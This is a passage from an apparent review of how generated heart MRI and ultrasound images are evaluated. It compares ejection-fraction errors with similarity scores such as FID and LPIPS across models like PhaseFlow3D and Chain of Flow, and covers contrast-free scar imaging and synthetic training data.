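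Davies and colleagues separated the variation that comes from the reader from the variation that comes from repeating the scan. They scanned 109 people, took them out of the machine and scanned them again, and three clinicians measured all the scans. Ejection fraction (EF) varied by 5.1 percent of its value when a clinician measured the same scan twice, and by 6.0 percent between the two scans. The team's software always gave the same answer for the same scan, but its EF still varied by 4.2 percent between scans because the slices never fall in exactly the same places. The minimal detectable change in EF was 8.7 percentage points for the clinicians and 7.0 for the software.

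Papers define that last quantity differently, so readers need to check each definition. In the MRI study, Davies and colleagues multiply the standard error of a single measurement by 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, while in the ultrasound study Dowsing and colleagues multiply it by 2. With the MRI study's formula, the ultrasound experts' figure would be about 11.4 points instead of 8.2, which is worse than the clinicians' 8.7 on MRI.

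Volume measurements also vary, and they vary most for small chambers relative to their size. The table lists limits of agreement for MRI volumes from *Dynamic right ventricular and atrial volume responses to exercise*, in which readers measured the hearts of healthy trained and untrained people. The table omits biases because they were at most 2 millilitres.

| | One reader, twice | Two readers |
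|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, end-diastole | ±10 ml (5%) | ±11 ml (5%) |
| Left ventricle, end-systole | ±10 ml (12%) | ±17 ml (22%) |
| Left atrium, fullest | ±4 ml (5%) | ±16 ml (18%) |
| Left atrium, emptiest | ±4 ml (18%) | ±10 ml (42%) |

In the example heart, a 17-millilitre error at end-systole alone would change the EF by 11 percentage points. The two readers' ICC for the atrium at its emptiest was 0.93, despite limits of agreement of ±42 percent. The participants were healthy and were scanned with a special technique for imaging during exercise, so these figures are only a rough guide to patients in an ordinary clinic.

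Software measurements differ from clinicians' about as much as ultrasound experts' own measurements differ between repeat scans. Roberts, Sanyaolu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function*, pooled 19 studies of software that measures ultrasound scans. For ejection fraction from two-dimensional scans, the limits of agreement between software and clinicians were −13.4 to 12.7 percentage points, with a mean absolute difference of about 5.2 points. They warn that errors of this size can move patients across the cut-offs that guide treatment.

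### The cut-offs doctors use

The new European Society of Cardiology guidelines (ESC, 2026) define heart failure with reduced EF as an EF below 50 percent and heart failure with preserved EF as an EF of 50 percent or more. The previous guidelines had a separate class for 41 to 49 percent. ESC dropped it because the disease in those patients is similar to that in people with lower EFs, and they probably respond to similar treatments.

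Individual treatments have their own cut-offs. ESC gives 35 percent or less as the level at which doctors recommend an implanted defibrillator, a device that can stop a fatal heart rhythm, for certain patients already on the best available drugs. Guideline Central (2026), a site that summarises medical guidelines, lists others among the new recommendations:

- 35 percent or less for planning a pacemaker that resynchronises the ventricles, in patients with symptoms and a particular electrical fault
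- 40 percent or less for ACE inhibitors, and below 50 percent for beta-blockers, in people whose hearts are abnormal but who have no symptoms yet
- 45 percent or more for the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide, in patients with heart failure and obesity

Ejection fraction (EF) thresholds are partly conventions. Mills and Singh (2026), in *Top Things to Know*, summarise a new international definition of heart failure, issued in June by four heart organisations including the ESC. The definition moves away from fixed EF thresholds, partly because EF varies with sex, age, ethnicity and the type of scan. The guidelines issued two months later still use fixed thresholds, and doctors need one to decide whether a patient should get a defibrillator.

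For patients close to a cut-off, a modest measuring error can change the decision. The generator described earlier has a bias of −3 points and a standard deviation of 6. For patients whose true EF is 38 percent, its readings average 35, so half of them would wrongly fall in the range for a defibrillator. About 12 percent of those with a true EF of 45 would too. Small errors also matter at the new boundary of 50 percent, which lies close to the normal range. If the end-systolic cavity is drawn 5 percent too large in every direction, a heart with a true EF of 56 reads as 49. A team that reports agreement for all patients together should therefore also count how many cross each cut-off relevant to the intended use.

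### When the measuring tool is wrong

Tracing thousands of hearts by hand takes too long, so researchers usually measure generated images with a segmentation network, almost always one trained on real scans. A generated image may differ from real scans in ways a person would not notice, and the network may then put the chamber wall in the wrong place. The researcher cannot tell whether the resulting error in ejection fraction came from the image or the network.

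A network trained on real images can perform badly on real images from another source. Gilbert, Marciniak and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Labeled Data From Existing Anatomical Models*, cite a network for outlining the left atrium whose Dice score fell from 0.75 to 0.10 on images from a different ultrasound machine. Their own experiments show that texture alone can affect performance. They made several sets of synthetic ultrasound images with the same heart shapes but in the style of different hospitals' scans, and trained a network on each set. The networks performed differently on the same real images, and the one trained on the texture least similar to those images did significantly worse than the others.

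Outlining software can also fail on unfamiliar anatomy. Davies and colleagues' software made a serious outlining error on about 1 in 479 images, mostly in rare situations that its training had not covered, such as a blood clot in the ventricle or fluid around the heart. Generated images may cause similar errors, because a generator can produce shapes that no patient has ever had.

Tool errors can make a generator look more accurate than it is. Where the heart wall in a generated image is blurred or missing, a network that has learned the usual shape of a heart may still draw a plausible outline. Suppose an expert measures an EF of 58 on a patient's real scan and 50 on the generated one, while the network measures 56 and 57. The generator's error is then 1 point by the network's measurements and 8 points by the expert's.

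Some teams generate an image from an outline and take the measurement from the outline. This avoids running a measurement tool on the image, but it assumes that the image matches the outline. Stojanovski, Hermida and colleagues (2023), in *Echo from noise*, found that a CycleGAN generating ultrasound images from outlines sometimes merged the walls of the atria, thickened the wall between the ventricles or collapsed a ventricle. Their diffusion model followed the outlines much better, at least in the examples they show. With a generator like the CycleGAN, the volume calculated from the outline would not reliably match the chamber in the image.

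Three precautions help, and they work best together. The first is to have experts trace a sample of the generated images, mixed with real ones so that the experts do not know which are which. Davies and colleagues object that expert tracing cannot serve as the truth, because the same clinician's tracings of an image vary, and they judge software by how consistent its results are. That is a reasonable way to compare measuring programs, but it would not be enough for a generator, since one that gave every patient the same heart would be perfectly consistent. A better answer to the objection is to have several experts trace each image and average their results. If their errors are independent, the average of four experts has half the random error of one.

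The second precaution is to measure with an independent segmenter, a network that played no part in building or choosing the generator. If the generator was trained using feedback from one network, measuring with that same network overstates agreement. A second network of a different design, trained on different scans, can expose this. Agreement between two networks is weaker evidence if both learned from the same public collection, because they may share faults. Similarly, Nishankar and colleagues' distances agreed with anomaly detectors that used the same features.

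The third is a baseline on real images. Before measuring generated images, the researcher runs the tool on real scans that experts have already traced. In *Cardiac function assessment with deep-learning-based automatic segmentation*, for example, the limits of agreement between automatic and semi-automatic outlines on real MRI scans were −5.0 to 5.9 points for EF and −8.3 to 12.0 millilitres for end-diastolic volume. Errors within these limits on generated images could come from the tool alone. The same tool should measure both the real and the generated scan. Davies and colleagues found an average difference of 12 millilitres between their software's and their clinicians' measurements of end-diastolic volume, so comparing a program's measurement of a generated heart with a clinician's measurement of the real one would add that offset to the generator's error.

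A baseline also shows how much of the disagreement comes from the real scan. If two real MRI scans of one person have limits of agreement of ±9 points, their differences have a standard deviation of about 4.6, and each scan contributes half the variance. For the generator whose differences have a standard deviation of 6, removing the real scan's share of the variance lowers that to about 5, so most of its error would remain even with a perfect reference.

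### Cardiologists trace synthetic hearts

Unusually, Gilbert and colleagues asked cardiologists to measure generated images. They began with 19 three-dimensional heart models built from CT scans, varied them to make 99 new shapes, and sliced each one to match a standard ultrasound view. A CycleGAN then made the slices look like ultrasound images. Each image had a known outline, taken from the heart model.

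The team randomly picked 20 images from each of three real collections and their synthetic counterparts, all showing four chambers at end-diastole. Two cardiologists traced the inner and outer borders of the left ventricle and the left atrium, although only one of them traced the third pair of collections. The main analysis uses the other cardiologist's tracings because the first one's had shifted noticeably between two sessions, which shows the risk of relying on a single expert. The first cardiologist's results, in an appendix, follow the same pattern.

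For the inner border of the left ventricle, which determines the ventricle's volume, the cardiologist agreed better with the known outlines on synthetic images than with the original human tracings on real ones. Agreement on the outer border was similar for both kinds of image, but agreement on the left atrium was worse for synthetic images. Gilbert and colleagues suggest this is because the heart models have complicated atria, while cardiologists usually draw the atrium as a simple half-ellipse. A generator could therefore draw the atrium correctly, and its outline could still disagree with an expert's tracing.

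Better agreement on synthetic ventricles is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the images are as good as real ones. Real images are used to compare two people, each with their own tracing habits, while synthetic images are used to compare a person with a computer model. Synthetic ventricles may also have clearer edges than real ones. The CT-based models had thinner heart walls than most human tracings of ultrasound, and the team concluded that differences in tracing style caused more of the disagreement in its experiments than differences in image texture.

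The cardiologists also saw only one frame of each heart. They normally watch the video, because the motion shows where the muscle wall begins, and Gilbert and colleagues think the missing motion lowered agreement on the real images. Experts have to work from still frames if a generator makes nothing else, but a team that generates videos should let its experts watch them.

The study did not report volumes or ejection fractions because some of the collections lacked the physical size of a pixel. Gilbert and colleagues argue that Dice scores can be used instead, citing earlier work on 12 sets of tracings in which higher Dice scores went with smaller EF errors (correlation −0.92). That relationship holds on average across methods but is not guaranteed for an individual patient. In the example heart with an EF of 60 percent, an outline 5 percent too large or too small in every direction has a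 Dice score of about 0.95. If the end-diastolic and end-systolic outlines are both too large by this amount, the measured EF is still 60 percent. If the end-diastolic outline is too small and the end-systolic one too large, the measured EF is 46 percent.

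## Generated hearts scored on both similarity and function

When a study reports both a similarity score and an ejection fraction (EF) error for the same generated hearts, readers can check whether the two measures rank models in the same order. PhaseFlow3D is the fullest example because Wang and colleagues calculated both measures for their complete system, five reduced versions of it and seven competing methods.

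### PhaseFlow3D and seven competitors

PhaseFlow3D takes the real scan of the full heart and calculates how far every point should move at each of 30 moments in the beat. The movement combines a pull towards the centre of the left ventricle, with a strength that the network sets for each patient, and a freer part that covers twisting and movement along the heart's length. Every generated frame is therefore a stretched copy of the patient's own scan and keeps most of its texture.

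Training also penalises errors in the end-systolic volume, the EF and the whole curve of volume against time. To calculate these, the software moves an outline of the full ventricle along with the picture and computes the volume inside it at each moment. The competing methods were trained on the same 255 patients without these penalties.

The table shows results for the 166 test patients, with EF errors in percentage points. In the main comparison, the team measured PhaseFlow3D by moving an expert's outline and the competitors by running a segmentation network on the generated frames. For the last column, the team ran the network on every method's frames and used the experts' outlines of the real scans as the ground truth.

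| | FID | LPIPS | EF error, main comparison | EF error, same measurement for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseFlow3D, complete | 2.02 | 0.017 | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| Direct Reg | 3.37 | 0.020 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| DragNet | 5.45 | 0.030 | 37.8 | 36.5 |
| SimVP | 6.08 | 0.023 | 27.0 | 26.2 |
| CVAE | 27.95 | 0.066 | 32.4 | 31.7 |
| LFDM | 82.53 | 0.200 | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| GAN-cMRI | 185.8 | 0.409 | 39.4 | 38.7 |
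| PhaseFlow3D without its motion decoder | 1.95 | 0.012 | 55.3 | about 55 |

DragNet predicts the heart's movement frame by frame. LFDM moves a compressed version of the image and then rebuilds it, which leaves visible artifacts. DragNet's FID is 15 times better than LFDM's, but its error in ejection fraction (EF) is 7 or 8 points higher.

The rank correlation between FID and EF error is 0.54 for the seven complete methods in the table, where 1 means the two rankings match and −1 means one reverses the other. This agreement comes from the methods at the two ends, PhaseFlow3D and GAN-cMRI, which is worst on both. Without them, the correlation is −0.3. Five methods are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but their FIDs differ up to 24-fold, and the methods with better FIDs did not have more accurate EFs.

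However, PhaseFlow3D has the best FID, LPIPS and EF error of the seven models, so choosing the model with the lowest FID would also have selected the one with the lowest EF error. It is also the only one trained on EF, which may explain its low EF error even if FID does not predict function.

Wang and colleagues describe the segmentation network's error, 5.5 points on real frames, as well below every gap between methods. This is true of the gaps between PhaseFlow3D and its competitors, which are at least 11.7 points, but Direct Reg and LFDM differ from each other by less than a tenth of a point. The network also supplied volumes for PhaseFlow3D's training, so it is not an independent measuring tool.

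Some generated hearts could not be measured because the network detected no ventricular cavity in them. This happened with every film from an eighth method, ConvLSTM, which the table therefore omits, and with 38 of GAN-cMRI's 166 films. The team calculated GAN-cMRI's EF error of 39.4 from the other 128 films, so that figure makes the method look better than it was by excluding its complete failures on nearly a quarter of patients.

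### Why a heart that hardly beats scores well

The version in the last row of the table produces hearts that hardly contract. It lacks the part that turns the network's prediction into movement, and instead rebuilds each frame from a compressed version of the scan. Its FID and LPIPS are better than those of every other method in the table. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the FID formula to features of whole films and is meant to respond to motion, but this version still came second on it, scoring 0.72 against 0.68 for the complete system and 1.04 for the best competitor.

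The main reason is that most of a heart scan stays still during a beat. Suppose the cavity of the left ventricle is a circle with a radius of 12 pixels when full and 8 when empty, in an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Its area falls from about 452 pixels to 201, which is a normal contraction. A model that leaves the cavity at its full size gets those 251 pixels wrong, or 1.5 percent of the image. The chest wall, the lungs and everything else hardly change, so the model gets them right by copying the input. The error is this large only near end-systole, and the LPIPS score is an average over all 30 frames.

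The two-dimensional version, PhaseFlow, provides a cleaner test because Wang and colleagues included a baseline that repeats the patient's one real frame 30 times, so the heart never moves. On 30 test patients, this baseline scored slightly better than PhaseFlow on LPIPS (0.022 against 0.023, where lower is better) and slightly worse on SSIM (0.950 against 0.956). Its EF error was 51.4 points, against 17.8 for PhaseFlow.

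FID did separate the frozen film (18.2) from PhaseFlow (12.7). But the frozen film also scored better than CVAE, which generates moving hearts with slightly blurred frames and had an FID of 26.0 and an EF error of 22.3 points. FID pools frames without regard to their order. Every frame of a frozen film is a realistic relaxed heart, and real films contain many of those. The frozen films contain no contracted hearts, but this probably shifts the average features only a little.

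A motionless heart does not always score better on similarity. Removing the motion decoder gave PhaseFlow3D its best LPIPS, but the same change worsened the two-dimensional model's FID from 12.7 to 89.6 and its LPIPS from 0.023 to 0.128, while the EF error grew only from 17.8 to 20.2 points. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

FID also tracked EF error better among the versions of PhaseFlow3D that kept the motion decoder. The complete system and four reduced versions had FIDs from 1.85 to 3.10 and EF errors from 12.6 to 18.5 points, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between the two. Removing the inward pull, for example, worsened FID from 2.02 to 2.16 and the EF error from 12.9 to 15.0 points. All five versions move a real scan and learned from some form of EF penalty. Among models this similar, a worse FID may well indicate worse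 motion, but this no longer held once the comparison included a model that made its images in another way.

One of the five was better than the complete system on both FID (1.85) and EF error (12.6 points). It assumed that the heart spends equal time contracting and relaxing, whereas the complete system uses more realistic timing. But its volumes over the whole beat were less accurate, and their average correlation with the real curve was 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the complete system. EF depends only on the largest and smallest volumes, so a generated heart can have the right EF even if it reaches those volumes at the wrong times. Studying how the heart fills therefore requires checking the volume curve as well.

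### Accurate function in unusable images

EF error can also mislead on its own. In PhaseFlow's main comparison, the lowest EF error, 15.5 points, came from EchoDiff, an ultrasound diffusion model that Wang and colleagues adapted to MRI. EchoDiff also had the worst FID (115) and SSIM (0.219) of all the methods. They suggest that its blurry frames happened to show cavities of about the right size at end-diastole and end-systole, without matching how the size changed between those two points.

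A version of PhaseFlow that never had to match the real frames pixel by pixel had an even lower EF error, 14.9 points. Its SSIM was 0.238, and the team describes its images as visually unusable. The EF error could improve despite the poor images because the team calculated EF by moving an expert's outline with the predicted motion, without examining the generated picture. A cardiologist tracing the ventricle on those frames might not have found it. The last column of the table for PhaseFlow3D is more convincing because its values were measured from what the frames show.

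In another of these experiments, the team dropped the penalty on volume errors from PhaseFlow's training. FID improved from 12.7 to 11.4 and LPIPS did not change, but the EF error rose from 17.8 to 26.8 points. A developer who used FID to decide whether to keep the penalty would have removed it.

The team also ran PhaseFlow on 136 patients from other hospitals and scanners without retraining it. FID improved from 12.7 to 4.8, but the error in EF, which measures how well the heart pumps, rose to 19.9 points. Part of the FID improvement may come from the larger sample, since FID falls as samples grow and the new set had 1,621 slices, compared with 298 in the original. LPIPS, which doesn't have that bias, also improved, from 0.023 to 0.016, so the generated frames probably were closer to the real ones.

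### An error of 13 points

PhaseFlow3D's EF error is half that of its best competitor, but it is still not small, and it varies widely between patients. Half of the patients had errors below 9.5 points, and a quarter had errors above 18.4, which is enough to make a normal heart look like one that might qualify for a defibrillator.

PhaseFlow3D could usefully be compared with a program that ignores the scan and predicts the average EF for every patient. If EFs follow a bell curve, that program's mean error is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. With the standard deviation of 17.1 points in Seyfarth and colleagues' real data, the error is 13.6 points, close to PhaseFlow3D's 12.9 or 14.6. It would probably be lower for the test patients here, because the motionless version's error implies that their average EF is about 55 and many of them have normal hearts, so their EFs should vary less.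 Wang and colleagues used a frozen heart as their simplest baseline, which is much easier to beat.

The model does extract something about the individual patient. The team used its predicted motion to calculate strain, the percentage by which the heart muscle shortens around its circumference. Normal hearts shortened by 11.3 percent and those with dilated cardiomyopathy by 3.3 percent. The other diseases fell in between, and the differences between groups were significant. A dilated ventricle is visibly enlarged at end-diastole, so a single frame can suggest that it is weak. But the strains were smaller than doctors usually measure, because the generated hearts contract too little.

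The team trained a network to tell real slices from generated ones, and its results pointed to the same fault. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.64 overall. It did best on frames from the middle of contraction, when the heart should be moving most, scoring 0.72.

Wang and colleagues call the remaining error substantial. They say it can't be compared with published limits of agreement between types of scan, and that those limits don't establish clinical equivalence. They also describe the generated motion as a prediction, not an observation, and ask for larger and more varied tests.

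### Chain of Flow

A model with more information about the patient should do better. *Chain of Flow* (Wu, Aung and colleagues, 2026) combines one MRI volume of the heart with the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), which supplies the timing of the beat. Like PhaseFlow3D, the system predicts movement and applies it to the real scan. Wu and colleagues tested it on 426 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and compared it with seven other methods and a diffusion version of the same system.

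Their measuring tool was more independent than PhaseFlow3D's. One segmentation network guided the training, and another, of a different design, measured the real and generated hearts. The measuring network was trained on data from 591 people who were not in the test. They calculated FID with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, so their FIDs can't be compared with those in the table above.

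Chain of Flow had the best FID (4.5) and the smallest EF error (12.3 points). Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.9, the strongest evidence here in favour of FID. Much of that correlation comes from four models that failed outright, with FIDs near 300 or above and EF errors between 100 and 2,032 points. EF runs from 0 to 100, so an average error of 2,032 means the software was measuring shapes that were not ventricles. FID separates such images well from realistic ones, but a person could do the same by looking at them.

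The scores were less reliable among the models that made recognisable hearts. The diffusion version of Chain of Flow had a better FID than MoFA-Video, a general video generator (8.8 against 19.5), and a better FVD, but its EF error was more than twice as large (47.6 points against 21.7). EchoDiffusion had the highest SSIM of all nine methods (0.986) and the second-highest PSNR, but its EF error was 53 points, and its error in stroke volume, the blood pumped per beat, averaged 76 millilitres. Both errors are about as large as a heart that hardly moved would produce.

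In another experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the model and patients the same and varied only the frame of the heartbeat from which generation started. Across the 11 starting frames they tried, FVD stayed between 11.3 and 15.1 and the left ventricle's Dice score between 0.82 and 0.85, but the EF error ranged from 30 to 115 points. They conclude that performance was broadly stable, which is true of the similarity scores but not of the EF error. The starting frame with the best FVD had an EF error of 77 points, while the two with the worst FVDs had the smallest errors, 30 and 31. The rank correlation between FVD and EF error over the 11 frames was −0.67, so a better FVD tended to go with a larger EF error.

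The EF errors can be safely compared only within each analysis. With the default starting frame, the error is 31 points here but 12.3 in the main comparison, so the two analyses must have differed in some way. An average error of 115 also suggests that a few absurd measurements dominate it. Still, a stable FVD and Dice score would hide this kind of failure.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed their failures by hand, pooling the worst tenth of patients by EF error with the worst tenth by anatomy, for 69 cases in all. In 43 of them the outlines of the chambers or muscle had broken down, and in 22 the heart looked normal but contracted too little. Under-contraction seems to be a common fault of models that start from a real frame, perhaps because a prediction that barely changes that frame is always fairly safe.

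The most attractive clinical use would be to update an old MRI scan with a new ECG, sparing the patient a second scan. The team tried this on 62 people with two visits. The Dice score of the left ventricle against the current scan was 0.57 with the old MRI as it was, and 0.73 after they aligned the old MRI to the current one. Alignment needs a frame from the current MRI, which a patient who skipped the scan would not have. The team did not test whether the result gave the patient's current EF, and they call this part of the work exploratory.

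### Ultrasound films with a requested ejection fraction

Some generators take a requested EF as input, so researchers can check whether the generated video matches it. Oladokun, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on heart ultrasound in *EchoLVFM*. The model generates a video from one or more real frames and a requested EF. The team segmented the ventricle in each video and compared the measured EF with the requested one.

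They ran two tasks on the same 100 test films, requesting the patient's true EF in one and a different EF, anywhere from 0 to 100, in the other. A version of the model that received half of the real frames had nearly the same FID on both tasks, 38.6 and 38.9, but its EF errors were 3.1 and 25.5 points. When the requested EF conflicted with the real frames, the model mostly followed the frames. FID barely changed because a film can look realistic with the wrong EF.

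The model with the best FID was also not the one that best matched the requested EF. Among the versions that started from a single frame, the one with the best FID (38.5) had EF errors of 9.1 points when asked for the true EF and 16.3 when asked for a changed one. A slower model, which needs 25 steps instead of EchoLVFM's one, had worse FIDs of 40.4 and 42.2 but smaller errors of 5.7 and 14.4. Another version tied for the smallest error on changed EFs with an FID of 49.3.

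Oladokun and colleagues also showed 120 films to two cardiologists, who correctly identified 58 percent as real or generated. The team calls this close to chance, but guessing would produce at least that many right answers (139 out of 240) less than 1 percent of the time.

### The shape of the right ventricle

When a generator makes single images that don't depict a particular patient, there is no patient's EF to check, but researchers can still compare the anatomy in real and generated images. Özdemir and Eroğul (2025), in *Diffusion Model-Based Augmentation Using Asymmetric Attention Mechanisms for Cardiac MRI Images*, trained a diffusion model on a public collection of heart MRI scans. Its FID was 77.8, better than the 117.7 and 228.0 of two GANs. They then measured the chambers in 100 real and 100 generated images and compared the distributions with a statistical test.

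The left ventricle came out well. Its area and roundness did not differ significantly, although the generated ones were slightly less elongated. The right ventricle, which wraps around the left in a crescent, was harder. Three measures of its shape differed significantly:

- Roundness, which is 1 for a perfect circle, averaged 0.17 in real images and 0.12 in generated ones.
- Eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and near 1 for a long thin shape, averaged 0.62 and 0.54.
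- Solidity, a shape's area divided by the area it would have with its hollows filled in, averaged 0.46 and 0.42.

The paper reports conflicting p-values for the area of the right ventricle. A plot gives 0.220, which is not significant, and a table gives 0.008, which is. If the plot is right, the model generated right ventricles of normal size but abnormal shape, and checking area alone would have missed the problem.

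The spread of the right ventricle areas matters more than either p-value. The average area was only 5 percent smaller in the generated images, but the standard deviation was 154 pixels, compared with 294 in the real ones. The model made far fewer unusually small or large right ventricles than the real collection contains, so a hospital that wanted examples of an enlarged one would get few from it.

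One of the paper's similarity scores points to the same problem, although Özdemir and Eroğul read it the other way. They calculated MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales, between pairs of generated images, and they define a lower value as more variety. Their model scored 0.925 and the better GAN 0.350, yet they present 0.925 as the best result. Taken literally, that score means the generated hearts looked very much alike, which would explain why their sizes varied so little. The same confusion about direction affects LPIPS when researchers use it to measure diversity.

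They conclude that 13 of their 20 measures did not differ significantly and that the remaining differences were clinically acceptable. But finding no significant difference among 100 images is weak evidence of agreement, and halving the variation in chamber size seems hard to accept for a model meant to supplement small collections.

### Scar images without an injection

Virtual native enhancement (VNE) is the best-tested case of using a generated heart image in place of a patient's real one. To find scarred heart muscle, doctors inject a contrast agent containing gadolinium and take an MRI scan some minutes later, when the agent has collected in the scar and makes it bright. This method is called late gadolinium enhancement (LGE). VNE generates a similar picture from two kinds of scan that need no injection, the cine film and a T1 map, which shows how quickly each point of tissue recovers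 its magnetisation after a radio pulse. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2026) lists the possible benefits as shorter, cheaper, needle-free examinations that are safer for people with advanced kidney disease.

This task is better posed than generating a heartbeat from one frame. Scarred muscle moves less and has a different T1, so the inputs contain evidence of the scar. Each patient can also have the real contrast scan, which gives researchers a ground truth for checking the generated image.

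*Toward Replacing Late Gadolinium Enhancement With Artificial Intelligence Virtual Native Enhancement* (Zhang, Burrage and colleagues, 2021) introduced virtual native enhancement (VNE) for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The study found that VNE agreed closely with late gadolinium enhancement (LGE) on lesion size and had better image quality. The next study, *Artificial Intelligence for Contrast-Free MRI* (2022), covered patients who had had a heart attack. The researchers trained a GAN on 775 patients and tested it on 68 others. Five people who did not know which images were which rated the VNE images as better quality than the real contrast scans. Scar size on VNE correlated with scar size on LGE at 0.89, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94.

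The method missed nearly a quarter of the scars, even though these results look close to ideal. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2023) reports a sensitivity of 77 percent and no false positives. The generated images looked better than the real ones but showed less of the disease. The review also notes that the study had no independent test. Quality control had removed 978 of the 4,271 original image sets, so the results may understate the method's errors on the poorer scans of an ordinary clinic.

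*Myocardial Scar Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence-Powered Contrast-Free MRI* (2026) has a much stronger design. Teams in Leeds and at Fuwai recruited new patients and used LGE to decide who had scar. A team in Oxford received only the scans made before the injection, generated the VNE images and scored them without seeing the LGE or any clinical information. VNE identified heart attack scars correctly in 87.5 percent of 136 cases. Accuracy was 94.4 percent in the 107 cases where confidence in the images was high. That implies an accuracy of only about 62 percent in the other 29, so knowing when to distrust the generated image was very useful.

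Scar size again correlated closely with LGE, at 0.90. The mean difference was 3.2 percent, with a reported 95 percent confidence interval of −10.4 to 16.8. A confidence interval for the mean of about 100 patients would be roughly ten times narrower, so these are almost certainly limits of agreement. For one patient, the two images could give scar sizes that differ by 10 points in one direction or 17 in the other. That may be precise enough to find a scar but not to track whether it has grown.

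The researchers asked four more clinical readers, who did not know the patients' details, whether the VNE image was adequate or they would go on to the contrast scan, which is close to the real decision. The readers accepted VNE in 69.7 percent of patients and would have gone on to the contrast scan in the rest.

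## Synthetic images as training data

Doctors use a VNE image to make decisions about the patient it shows, but no doctor has to look at generated images used to train another program. The program will work on real scans, so its performance on those scans is what matters. Several teams have also tested whether training on images from a generator with a better FID produces a better program.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

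To test generated images as training data, a researcher can train a program to outline the left ventricle using generated images and their outlines, then run it on real scans from patients whom neither the program nor the generator has seen. An identical program trained on real scans outlines the left ventricle in the same patients. The difference between the two programs' scores measures how much the generated images helped or hurt. Researchers often call this design train-on-synthetic, test-on-real.

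In their experiments with converted scans, Konz and colleagues did the reverse, training networks on real scans and then applying them to generated ones. This shows whether an existing program can read the images. Training on generated images also tests their variety, so a generator that produced the same perfect heart 10,000 times would do very badly as a source of training data, even though an existing program would read its images well.

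Generated images can replace real ones or add to them, and the two uses need different comparisons. A hospital that cannot share its scans may want to publish a synthetic set instead. The synthetic set succeeds if programs trained on it do as well as programs trained on the real scans. A laboratory with only 50 annotated scans may want to add 200 generated ones. The generated scans are then useful only if programs trained on all 250 do better than programs trained on the 50 real scans alone.

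A laboratory that adds synthetic images to its training data should also compare them with ordinary augmentation, the routine practice of flipping, rotating or blurring real training images to get more examples. Augmentation takes very little computation, so a generator that takes days to train ought to produce better results.

Generated images can help train the outlining program even though the generator learned only from real ones. The generator may combine features of different patients, and it may have learned from unannotated scans, which the program could not have used directly.

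### Replacing and adding across 160 studies

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed 160 studies. Programs trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than programs trained on real ones, with a median change in Dice of −10.2 percent for segmentation. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised the median Dice by 1.2 percent. The gains were larger for classification, where the program sorts images into categories such as healthy and diseased. Median accuracy rose by 4.3 percent and recall, the share of diseased cases the program finds, by 5.3 percent.

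These medians probably overstate how useful synthetic images are for training. The reviewers judged only 60 of the studies, or 38 percent, to have a low risk of bias, and laboratories are more likely to publish an experiment in which the synthetic images helped. The studies also differed so much, and reported their statistics so incompletely, that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues described the results without pooling them. Any of these problems could account for the 1.2 percent gain in Dice. However, 119 of the studies used GANs, so the 10.2 percent loss from replacing real images may be smaller with newer generators.

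Replacing real training images with synthetic ones has sometimes reduced accuracy very little. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples in developing acute myeloid leukemia* describes programs that recognise this blood cancer, or one of its subtypes, in microscope images. The researchers replaced the real training images a tenth at a time until all were synthetic. Accuracy on real patients stayed stable in all three tasks as the synthetic share grew. The researchers started from pre-trained programs, which may have needed to learn less from the new images.

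### Whether FID predicts the gain

Training a program on every candidate set of images takes time, so a developer would like to pick the generator with the lowest FID and train only once. Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this shortcut in *The Beauty or the Beast*. They trained VQ-VAE2 (which compresses images and rebuilds them), the GAN StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model on tissue slides and on chest X-rays of children. They then added each generator's images to the real training set and measured how many percentage points a classifier's accuracy on real test images changed.

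| | Tissue: FID | Tissue: change | X-rays: FID | X-rays: change | Cropped X-rays: FID | Cropped X-rays: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE2 | 201.9 | −5.7 | 45.6 | +1.0 | 81.6 | +1.6 |
| StyleGAN2 | 82.4 | +0.1 | 9.9 | −1.9 | 14.1 | +1.4 |
| Diffusion | 62.6 | +3.6 | 25.7 | −0.6 | 39.1 | +8.0 |

On tissue slides, FID ranked the generators in the same order as the gains from training on their images. On X-rays the order was reversed, and the GAN with by far the best FID lowered accuracy the most. But none of the three changes on the original X-rays was statistically significant. With 624 test images and an accuracy near 85 percent, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, so chance could easily have produced the reversal. On the tissue slides, ordinary augmentation did as well as the best generator, with a gain of 4.1 points.

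The last two columns of the table come from a problem the team found in the X-rays. Most images of healthy children had a letter R in about the same place, and classifiers tended to rely on the letter instead of the lungs. StyleGAN2 reproduced the letter accurately, while the diffusion model garbled it.

The letters on the X-rays distorted a second test, in which Xing and colleagues trained a network on generated X-rays alone and then adjusted only its last layer on real ones. The network trained on StyleGAN2's images scored 1.8 points higher than one trained on real images. After the researchers cropped out the letters, it scored 13.3 points lower, while the network trained on the diffusion model's images stayed within a point of the one trained on real images. Testing on real patients had not revealed that the network relied on the letters, because the test X-rays carried the same ones.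 Test scans from another hospital, with other labels and machines, would have been a better check.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Chain of Flow, compared many more versions of their generators in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*. Their first task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. The training set had 78,537 photographs without referable glaucoma and only 2,616 with it. To balance the groups, the team generated 75,921 glaucoma images, about 29 for every real one. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that actually have the disease.

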